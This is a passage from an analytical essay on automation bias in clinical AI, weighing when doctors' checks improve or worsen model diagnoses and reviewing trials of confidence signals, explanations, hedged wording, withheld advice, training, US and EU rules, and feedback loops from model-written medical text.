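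The essay gives two reasons why doctors would make a good model's results worse. One is that they may lose skill as they rely on AI. The other is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate. The essay describes this aversion as strongest among highly trained experts. That is hard to reconcile with the recent study, in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought an AI or a human had written them. The kidney specialists may have rejected GPT-5's suggestions simply because they preferred their own diagnoses, and they might have rejected a colleague's suggestions too.

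The essay bases its claim that models are already better largely on tests whose conditions favoured the model. In one, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In another, Google's AMIE questioned simulated patients, and physician judges rated its history-taking favourably 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the doctors. An earlier trial involved real patients but covered only the narrow task of adjusting insulin doses. People with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 with standard care.

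Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that a few recent studies still found doctors matching or beating AI. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Bentegeac and colleagues cite less favourable evidence from a 2026 review of 4,609 studies, in which models outperformed humans in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. But many of those studies tested now-obsolete models, so the review probably understates what current models can do.

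Two of the four authors have money at stake. Medical Economics reports that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and that Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI, among other AI ventures. These interests are a good reason to check which studies the authors chose, but they don't make the meta-analysis wrong. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacked the journal for publishing the essay.

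John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, responded that physicians "have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Whyte asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Many people wouldn't, but that doesn't show which option is safer. The association also represents doctors, who have a stake in the answer.

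A more substantial reply came from the oncologist Vinay Prasad, who argues that the models in these studies had a hidden advantage because a human expert had assembled, checked and edited each case first. Prasad adds that AMIE went from beating doctors in a text simulator to 56 percent on a hundred real patients. That figure would mean more alongside the score of unaided doctors on the same patients, but the general point is strong. The essay compares medicine with chess, where by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers. But a chess program has the whole board, while someone has to find out what is wrong with a patient before a model can reason about it.

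There is also direct evidence that doctors can improve a model's answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* analyzed more than 2,000 written cases and found that groups combining physicians and language models outperformed individual physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. These groups pooled their diagnoses, so no doctor could veto a model's answer. The kidney specialists did have a veto, and used it to keep 93 wrong answers. Combining doctors' diagnoses with a model's may therefore help even where giving doctors the final say does not.

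### When a check pays for itself

Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *r* the chance that the doctor corrects a wrong answer, and *w* the chance that she spoils a right one. Then

joint accuracy = *m*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *m*)*r*

The first part is the model's right answers that survive her check, and the second is its wrong answers that she puts right. The pair beats the model alone only if

(1 − *m*)*r* > *mw*

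A clinician "spoils" an answer when the model was right but her final decision is wrong, usually because she kept a mistake she had already made.

This table applies the formula to 1,000 answers, with a doctor who corrects 30 percent of the model's errors.

| Model's accuracy | Right answers she spoils | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 30 | 45 | 88.5% |
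| 90% | 2% | 30 | 18 | 91.2% |
| 98% | 2% | 6 | about 20 | 96.6% |
| 98% | 0.5% | 6 | about 5 | 98.1% |

With the 90 percent model, she improves on it as long as she changes fewer than one in 30 of its right answers to wrong ones. With the 98 percent model, the limit is about one in 160. If she changed 2 percent of right answers to wrong ones, she would therefore improve the first model's results but worsen the second's. Even if she caught every one of the better model's errors, she would have to spoil fewer than about one right answer in 49 to improve on it.

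The dermatology study provides real decisions for the same calculation. Doctors corrected 31 of CORA's 92 wrong answers (*r* = 0.34) but changed 67 of its 644 right answers to wrong ones (*w* = 0.10). To match CORA's accuracy on its own, they could have changed only 31 right answers to wrong ones. In the kidney trial, the 93 uncorrected answers alone make *w* at least 0.38, even if GPT-5 was right whenever the physician was initially right.

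The formula supports the JAMA essay's warning, but it doesn't make the harm inevitable. A doctor who accepted every answer the model gave would neither fix its errors nor spoil its correct answers, so the result would match the model's. The essay's conclusion depends on the prediction that doctors will keep overruling models at a rate that made sense when the models were worse. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that doctors are likely to make more mistakes when they overrule AI recommendations. If doctors come to trust better models more, *w* will fall, but *r* will probably fall too, because doctors will check less and the remaining errors will be harder to spot.

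Hospitals and courts also influence both numbers. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), a BMJ article, gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and taking the risk that the software was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and is not a dependable failsafe. If overruling the software means more work and risk for a doctor than agreeing with it, she will let through some errors she had recognised.

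### What average accuracy leaves out

So far every error has counted the same, but a delayed prescription for hay fever is nothing like a missed meningitis. If the errors a doctor corrects do average harm *H*₁, and the ones she introduces do average harm *H*₂, checking reduces total harm when

(1 − *m*)*rH*₁ > *mwH*₂

In the third row of the table, she corrects 6 errors and introduces about 20. Her changes still reduce total harm if the errors she corrects are, on average, more than 3.3 times as harmful as the ones she introduces. But the errors she introduces could be the more harmful ones, since a doctor can wrongly overrule a model on a heart attack as well as on a rash. The accuracy figures in these trials don't show which case is more common.

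A model with high average accuracy can also do badly on some kinds of cases. Suppose a model is right 99 percent of the time for the 95 percent of patients with common problems, and 70 percent of the time for the 5 percent with unusual ones, so its overall accuracy is 97.6 percent. A doctor who corrects 30 percent of the model's errors but changes 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones would lower overall accuracy to 93.4 percent if she checked every patient. If she checked only the unusual patients, she would raise it to 97.8 percent. Checking this way makes sense only if someone can tell which patients are unusual, and models' stated confidence has so far been a poor guide to that.

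The trials probably underestimate *r*, because their doctors judge written cases and can't examine the patient. At the bedside, a doctor may notice that a patient described as comfortable is grey and sweating, or press on an abdomen and find it rigid. If a model makes a mistake because the notes leave something out, a more accurate model reading the same notes may repeat it.

Anyone working in a clinic can quickly recognise some of a model's errors using only local knowledge. The physicians who reviewed an AI tool in Kenyan clinics found that it had read "FGC" as female genital circumcision, when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 percent as abnormal, although that is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

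### Advice in Kenyan clinics

The tool belongs to Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the care is provided by clinical officers, who are not physicians but diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of study and, usually, a supervised year. By mid-2024 they could press a button in the electronic health record to send their notes to GPT-4o and get advice.

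For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which an officer had used the system. In 62 percent of the visits, the officer changed nothing in response to its advice. The advice included something potentially harmful in 115 visits, and the final notes wholly or partly reflected the harmful advice in 67 of those (58 percent). Officers acted on only 22 percent of the beneficial advice. The researchers found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

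Taken at face value, the results show that these officers were more likely to accept bad advice than good, which would make them worse than no check at all. But part of the difference may come from how the reviewers counted. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already written down. An officer could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, but had to change the plan to follow good advice. An officer who never read the tool's output would therefore have been counted as accepting the bad advice and rejecting the good.

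Penda then redesigned the tool to run in the background and show a green, yellow or red signal. Red marked serious concerns, which the officer had to acknowledge. Much of the work went into timing the advice. In early tests, it arrived as the patient was leaving for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. People also learned to ignore red alerts when there were too many.

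*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the new version over 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. The share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45 to 35 percent during the study, so the officers seem to have learned what would trigger one. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Several authors work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model.

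*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial, led by researchers from outside Penda, that enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. The researchers counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Failures occurred in 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so the result makes a large benefit unlikely but leaves a small one possible. The trial was far too small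 to detect rare harms.

The officers' notes did improve, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the JAMA essay, urges caution about such measures. Hospitals have tracked processes associated with good outcomes for decades, and a better process doesn't always make patients healthier. Many of Penda's patients had infections that would have cleared up under either plan, which may be one reason the better notes made so little visible difference.

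The trial also gives the best field evidence of under-reliance. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their choice unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 634 of those, it had judged the advice sound, so the officers' main failing was not fully following good advice.

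*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) uses the Kenyan results to illustrate why researchers should measure a model's output, clinicians' use of it and patients' outcomes separately. Officers can ignore good advice and catch bad advice, so the quality of the advice doesn't by itself determine how much it helps or harms patients. The trial had no group in which GPT-4o made the decisions itself, so it can't show whether patients would have done better that way. Even in such a group, someone would have had to examine the patients and write the notes that the model read.

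## What brings trust closer to accuracy?

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a randomized trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026. It provides the most direct evidence that a small change on the screen can help doctors deal with faulty advice. In the team's earlier trial, planted errors had misled physicians despite 20 hours of AI training. In the new trial, half of the physicians also saw a warning signal beside each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The evidence for other measures, such as explanations and further training, is weaker or more mixed, and some of them can also make doctors reject good advice.

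### A traffic light beside the advice

Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a confidence rating for each recommendation, colour-coded like a traffic light.

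According to the trial's registered plan, the rating was the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100 percent, and orange in between. The advice itself came from ChatGPT-5.1, so only two of the three models were rating another model's advice.

The score depended mostly on the final diagnosis. The registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2026) gives 18 points for the most accurate top diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable one, and 1 for each plausible alternative or correct finding. The 95 percent interval for the 7.6-point gain ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be barely noticeable or quite large.

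That gain is an average over sound and flawed advice. If it all came from the three flawed cases, the physicians scored about 15 points higher on those. But a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 5 on the sound ones would give almost the same average, so the trial's main result doesn't show whether the signal also put doctors off good advice. It also doesn't show whether the signal slowed them down, because the researchers did not register time per case as an outcome.

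The two additions should also work differently. The traffic light can show a doctor which answers to doubt. ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is the same number for every case, so it can only change how much she trusts the model in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias, and the benchmark figure is meant to set such expectations. Because the treatment group saw both additions, the trial can't show whether either would have worked alone. Testing that would take four groups, one with neither addition, one with each alone, and one with both. The traffic light seems more likely to have had the larger effect, since these physicians had already taken a course on what the models get wrong.

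The traffic light may also work less well on a model's own mistakes than on planted ones. In the altered case from the earlier trial, the advice suggested ALS although the patient's antibodies pointed to myasthenia gravis. Any of the three models could have detected the contradiction because the antibody result was still in the case. When ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, something in the case has often caused it, and that may cause the other models to make mistakes too.

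Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80 percent and its answer is wrong. If one model rates the answer at 95 percent and the other two at 30, the average is 52 and the light is red. If two models rate it at 95 and one at 30, the average is 73 and the light is still red. If all three rate it at 90, the light turns orange, as it would for a correct answer with the same ratings. Averaging therefore protects fairly well against errors that only one or two models make, but not against errors all three share. A trial with ChatGPT's natural errors would show how common these shared errors are.

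### Less trust, or better judgment?

A measure can reduce over-reliance just by making people suspicious of all advice. To find out whether it does more than that, researchers need to count how often people accept and reject both correct and incorrect advice, with and without the measure. In this invented example, doctors receive 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them correct.

| | Right advice, followed | Right advice, rejected | Wrong advice, followed | Wrong advice, rejected |
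|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 72 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| General warning | 60 | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Case-by-case signal | 71 | 9 | 5 | 15 |

The test compares the share of right advice that doctors follow with the share of wrong advice that they follow. With the general warning, both fall by 15 points, from 90 to 75 percent for right advice and from 60 to 45 percent for wrong advice. The doctors become more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad, and they reject 12 more good answers and 3 more bad ones. With the case-by-case signal, they still follow 89 percent of the right advice but only 25 percent of the wrong advice.

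Many studies don't report enough to apply this test. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures, the share of people who switch to the AI's answer and how far people move towards it. Both measures would decrease in the second and third rows of the table, so a researcher who saw only that decrease could mistake general suspicion for better judgment. Other studies report only whether people do better with AI than without it, but a fall in one kind of mistake can hide a rise in the other.

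If both percentages fall but by different amounts, the result depends on how often each kind of advice matters. When researchers have recorded the doctors' first answers, they can calculate

change in right decisions = *N*₁ × (change in share of corrections accepted) + *N*₂ × (change in share of wrong suggestions resisted)

Here *N*₁ is the number of cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right, and *N*₂ is the number where the doctor was right and the model was wrong. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, *N*₁ was 171 and *N*₂ was 48. A measure that made those doctors resist 20 percent more of the wrong suggestions would have prevented about 10 errors. It would have caused about as many if it had also made them accept 6 percent fewer corrections. General warnings are therefore a poor choice when a model is more accurate than its users, unless the errors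 they prevent are much more harmful than the ones they cause.

### Do explanations help?

Explanations are supposed to bring trust closer to accuracy because they give the reader something to check. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes the argument that a clinician who gets only an answer from a system can't know when to rely on it. One of Hildt's examples is a program in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to probable cardiac arrests. It recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner, but in a randomized trial, dispatchers who received its alerts didn't identify significantly more arrests than those who didn't. They may have ignored the alerts because the program gave no reasons, though its many false alarms could also explain it, and nobody has studied which it was.

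*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of image-based AI with 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes of patients' acute respiratory failure. Physician's Weekly reports that they judged two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Some clinicians also saw an explanation of each prediction.

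Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 points when they saw standard predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points with biased predictions, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce that fall. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some explanations showed that the model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood those explanations should have discounted the predictions.

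Later work on explaining AI predictions from images has also been disappointing. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw the AI's prediction. Highlighting the parts of the scan behind the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5 percent, but this further increase wasn't statistically significant.

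A language model can explain its answer in sentences, which should be easier to check than a coloured patch on an X-ray. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested such explanations in 2026 with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases. One group worked without GPT-4. The others saw its answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in its answers.

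Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone. The bare diagnosis gave a gain of 5.0 points and the ranked list 2.5, neither statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures on what the radiologists followed give only partial support for that:

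| GPT-4's answer | Share of GPT-4's answers that were right | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses (counting the first) | 65% | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

The last two columns cover right diagnoses with a correct explanation and wrong diagnoses with an incorrect one. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses as often as those who saw almost no reasoning. When a right diagnosis came with faulty reasoning, they followed it 94.0 percent of the time, slightly more than when the reasoning was correct. We would expect the opposite if they had been checking the steps. Some of the benefit arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, but Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage after adjusting for this.

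The result for the ranked list is more striking, because doctors are trained to think in such lists. The researchers suggest that five named options look complete, so readers stop searching for a sixth. The comparison is somewhat rough, because GPT-4 was wrong on seven cases in the list format and four or five in the others, so the radiologists weren't shown the same errors in each format. Some would also have reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided. But the difference between 80 and 30 percent is large enough to make a list of alternatives look like a poor safeguard.

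The longer formats also take longer to read. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words and the bare answers 63, a difference of about half a minute per case at an ordinary reading speed.

Citations are a more promising kind of explanation, since a source exists independently of the model. In the dermatology study, by the majority view of the doctors who rated each question, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when at least one citation supported its answer and 65.8 percent when none did. But only about 61 percent of the individual citations supported the answer they accompanied, so doctors couldn't assume that a given citation did.

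Always relying on citations would have helped doctors only slightly. In 219 decisions, either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both, and doctors ended up with the right answer in 141 of them. They would have been right in 146 if they had switched to CORA's answer whenever they saw a supporting citation and never otherwise, and in 171 if they had accepted every answer from CORA. The citations carried some information, but doctors read them too unreliably to do better than they would have by always accepting the answers of a fairly accurate model.

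### Answering before looking

If doctors commit to an answer before they see the model's, as Brode recommends, the advice can't shape their first impression. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 43 physicians committed first and 27 saw the AI's opinion first. The two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly.

The order did matter for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on these parts (95 percent interval 1.1 to 16). Those who committed first also took longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but it grew to a minute and a half, and became significant, when the researchers left out six participants who hadn't followed the instructions. An extra minute per patient is a substantial delay if the model doesn't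 save time elsewhere. In the meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, three studies that measured time found no overall saving from working with a model.

The lower score for committing first is probably due to doctors defending their own answers and rejecting good advice. Clinicians interviewed for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, a study of Google's AMIE, tended to keep the list of diagnoses they had made unaided, and the researchers thought their two-stage design might have made this worse. The kidney specialists who kept 93 wrong answers after seeing GPT-5's correct ones had also committed first.

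However, the trial did not fairly test the measure's main purpose. The AI alone scored 87 percent, so whichever order made physicians follow it more would have looked better. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's should help when the AI is wrong, but the trial included no deliberate errors to test this. We still need a trial that gives physicians in both orders the same mixture of right and wrong advice and counts how often they follow or reject each kind.

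People who give their own answer before seeing an AI's may still change it for the worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an estimate from an AI (not a language model) and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25 percent threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

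Forcing people to think before they accept advice has also had mixed results outside these trials. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed fewer wrong suggestions when the software made them think first, for instance by asking for their own decision, but liked those designs least. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites work in which such designs worsened automation bias, and warns that physicians may tire of the prompts.

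Software could at least stop the model from copying the doctor's answer, by recording that answer and withholding it until the model has given its own. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's opinion, but the instruction was not enough to keep the two opinions independent.

### Wording that admits doubt

If confident wording causes over-trust, the obvious remedy is wording that shows when the model's answer is uncertain. Clinicians have asked for this, and those in the AMIE study said it would probably have affected how much they trusted the suggestions.

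In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people judged a model's answers more accurately when the explanations reflected its internal confidence. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested expressions of doubt in medical answers. For their study, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 people answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, participants agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. An exploratory analysis suggested that they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

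Neither experiment tested clinicians at work, and both results depend on doubt being expressed mainly where answers are likely to be wrong. The researchers could arrange that, but a real model has to estimate its own chance of error, and the models that Omar and colleagues tested did this poorly. Hedges based on such estimates would appear on right answers almost as often as on wrong ones. Readers would then trust every answer a little less, as with the general warning in the table.

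Hedged wording takes almost no time to read. Its main drawback is that doctors may reject good advice, and some of that is unavoidable. If a model hedges on answers that are right 70 percent of the time, doctors who ignore those answers lose seven good ones for every three bad ones they avoid. It would be better if doctors responded to a hedge by checking the answer. This takes time, but only for the answers most likely to need checking. The check would be quicker if the hedge gave a specific doubt, such as "This depends on whether her kidney function is normal," because the doctor would know what to look up, which isn't true of "I may be mistaken."

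### Withholding advice

A system can also withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong, so the doctor can't follow it and doesn't have to interpret a warning. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tried this with software that predicts which emergency patients will die or need intensive care, and which will return within 30 days. A second program, the auditor, hid predictions that it estimated were likely to be wrong or unusually uncertain.

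The study used hundreds of thousands of records from hospitals in Boston and Nashville, but no clinician took part. The researchers treated the decisions in the records as what clinicians would do alone, and simulated how they would respond to the software. The simulated clinicians responded only when the software predicted a worse outcome than they had expected. For example, they always accepted such a warning about patients who were old or had many illnesses, and accepted one in five of the others. When the software was more accurate than the clinicians, the combination with hidden predictions did better than the clinicians alone, and results were no less fair across groups defined by race, age and sex.

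That makes withholding worth a proper trial, but real clinicians may not behave like the simulated ones. If they know a filter has removed the doubtful answers, they may check the remaining ones less. They may also take silence as reassurance, which would turn a possible commission error into an omission error. Brown and colleagues say researchers would need to study the effects on trust before hospitals hid any predictions.

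How much good advice the doctor loses depends on how well the auditor can pick out errors. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the auditor hides 15, of which 6 are wrong and 9 are right. The remaining 85 answers are 95 percent accurate, and the doctor loses one and a half right answers for each wrong one removed. If the auditor does no better than chance, the doctor loses nine right answers for each wrong one, and the remaining answers are no more accurate than before.

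A strict filter would also leave many questions unanswered. CORA checked whether the passages it had found were enough to answer a question, and searched again if they weren't. The passages passed this check within three rounds for only 45 percent of 4,855 dermatology exam questions. A version that answered only those questions would have been of little use to a busy doctor, who would probably turn to a general chatbot with no filter.

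Withholding an answer adds no reading time, but the doctor then has to work the problem out herself. This is arguably right for the hardest cases, as long as she has the time and knows that an answer was withheld.

### Training

The idea of training people to resist automation bias comes from aviation. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* describes a flight simulator study in which participants who were taught about automation bias and told to verify the system's output performed better than those who weren't. Pairs were just as prone to the bias as people flying alone.

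There is less evidence from medicine. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a pilot in which 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. They were more accurate after using it. This improvement shows that the chatbot's advice was useful, but the pilot can't show whether the lecture helped, because no group skipped it.

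Training may well help doctors get more out of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent studies suggesting that doctors benefit more from a model when they have learned how to use it. Spotting bad advice is a different skill, and the physicians in Pakistan were still misled even though they had learned to evaluate a model's output.

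A more demanding course would let doctors practise on errors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, along with an independent first assessment. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, recommend that supervisors have trainees state their own reasoning before they look at the AI's. Neither paper tested its proposal. Practising on errors makes sense because a doctor who uses an accurate model may go months without knowingly meeting a mistake. But if half the advice in the simulator is wrong, she may also learn to distrust a model that is nearly always right. Any test of such a course should therefore include plenty of sound advice and count how much of it the trainees reject.

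A 20-hour training course, spread over 2,000 consultations, works out to 36 seconds each. That is less time than committing to an answer first seems to take, but the training would have to keep working for all 2,000 consultations, and nobody has followed doctors for long enough after training to know whether it does.

### What the rules require

American and European rules both address automation bias. A 2016 US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images. It must support health professionals, not patients, and let those professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on it.

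The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in non-binding guidance how it applies these conditions. In the current version, from January 2026, the agency treats automation bias as a threat to independent review, especially when a decision is urgent. A doctor with no time to examine the basis for a recommendation may accept it anyway, so software for time-critical decisions generally doesn't qualify for the exemption.

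In the previous version, from 2022, the FDA also reasoned that people are more likely to over-rely on a single recommendation than on a list of options, and software that gave only one generally fell outside the exemption. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. The radiology experiment offers some support for this change, since doctors followed wrong advice far more often when it came at the top of a list. The evidence for requiring independent review is weaker. Being able to inspect the reasons for an answer is valuable, but in most of these experiments it did little to stop doctors from following a wrong one.

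Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Medical software counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, which covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A general chatbot that its developer doesn't offer for medical purposes usually falls outside this category, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

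Article 14 requires that users be made aware of over-trust and have the means to act on that awareness, but it doesn't limit how often they may follow wrong advice or require companies to measure it. A manufacturer could probably meet much of the requirement with clear instructions and a warning, which may only lower trust in correct and wrong advice alike. The four-outcome test would be a more demanding standard, and companies have time to adopt it. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules, which now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that triage emergency patients, from 2 December 2027.

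## What is the self-referential learning loop, and which of its links exist?

The self-referential learning loop is the idea that language models will learn from earlier models' errors on a large enough scale to make both models and clinicians worse. Most remedies for over-trust act when someone reads a model's answer, but an error the reader misses can stay in a patient's record or a published paper, where a later model may learn from it. The loop's early links exist, since language models now help write many medical papers and patients' notes, and developers train models on both kinds of text. It is far less certain how much model-written medical text is used in training and how many errors it contains.

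### The argument in five premises

Choudhury and Chaudhry described the loop in an opinion article in the Journal of Medical Internet Research. Their argument comes down to five premises:

1. Clinicians come to trust language models more and use them for more tasks.
2. Models therefore write a growing share of medical text, including papers, teaching material and summaries of patients' records.
3. Developers train later models on that text.
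4. Once model-written text dominates the training data, the models' accuracy falls.
5. Clinicians who have lost skill through lack of practice don't notice the decline.

The last premise leads back to the first because clinicians who don't notice the decline keep using the models, which keep producing text that later models are trained on.

The paper's figure has three panels. The first shows clinicians' trust in AI rising as their skills fall, from time T1 to Tn. The second shows the training data changing from mostly human-written to increasingly AI-generated. The third shows the models' accuracy, which rises while they learn from a mixture of sources and falls after a tipping point. Choudhury and Chaudhry call the period after that point the self-referential zone, and users' skills begin to decline at the same time.

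The paper is conceptual, so these curves aren't based on measurements, and it describes the loop as "theoretical at this stage". Choudhury and Chaudhry worry more about students never acquiring clinical skills than about experienced doctors losing them, which they don't claim will happen.

In the figure, trust keeps rising in the first panel even though accuracy eventually falls in the last, so users must be unable to see the decline. But if a model began to miss obvious cases of pneumonia, a hospital would presumably stop using it. Developers should notice too, because they test each new model against the previous one, and they can keep selling the old one if the new one does worse. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for things that tests rarely cover, such as unusual diseases.

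Choudhury and Chaudhry concede that strict quality control can reduce the problem in models tailored to medicine, such as Google's Med-PaLM. They expect a different problem in these models, which may entrench the treatments and schools of thought that prevailed when their carefully chosen training texts were collected.

In this invented example, nothing in the records is false. Two drugs work equally well, and doctors prescribe drug A to 60 percent of patients. A model trained on their records always suggests A. Doctors follow the suggestion half the time and otherwise prescribe as before, so the share of patients on A becomes

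0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%

After another round it is 90 percent. If drug B is better for some patients, there are now far fewer records from which to learn this.

### When would model-written text make the data worse?

Doctors make mistakes in their notes too, so the effect on the training data depends on what the model-written text replaces. Let *s* be the share of documents that models write, *e* the share of those that contain an error at first, and *c* the share of these faulty documents that people correct. Let *h* be the share of human-written documents with an error. Then

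change in the share of faulty documents = *s* × [*e*(1 − *c*) − *h*]

Suppose models write 30 percent of documents, 5 percent of their drafts contain an error, and 3 percent of human-written documents do. If people correct 60 percent of the faulty drafts, 2 percent of the model-written documents are still wrong, and the training data contain 27 faulty documents per thousand, compared with 30 if people had written them all. If people correct only 20 percent, the data contain 33. The loop depends on over-trust because over-trust affects *c*, the share of faulty drafts that people correct.

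However, counting errors doesn't show whether the same error is being repeated. Different doctors make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when a model learns from all of their notes. But a popular model can make the same mistake in a thousand notes, and a model trained on those notes can't distinguish the repetition from a consensus among doctors.

### How much medical text do models write?

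The best measurements of LLM-assisted writing concern journal papers. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Dmitry Kobak and colleagues examined more than 15 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They looked for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release, and used data from earlier years to predict how often these words would otherwise have appeared.

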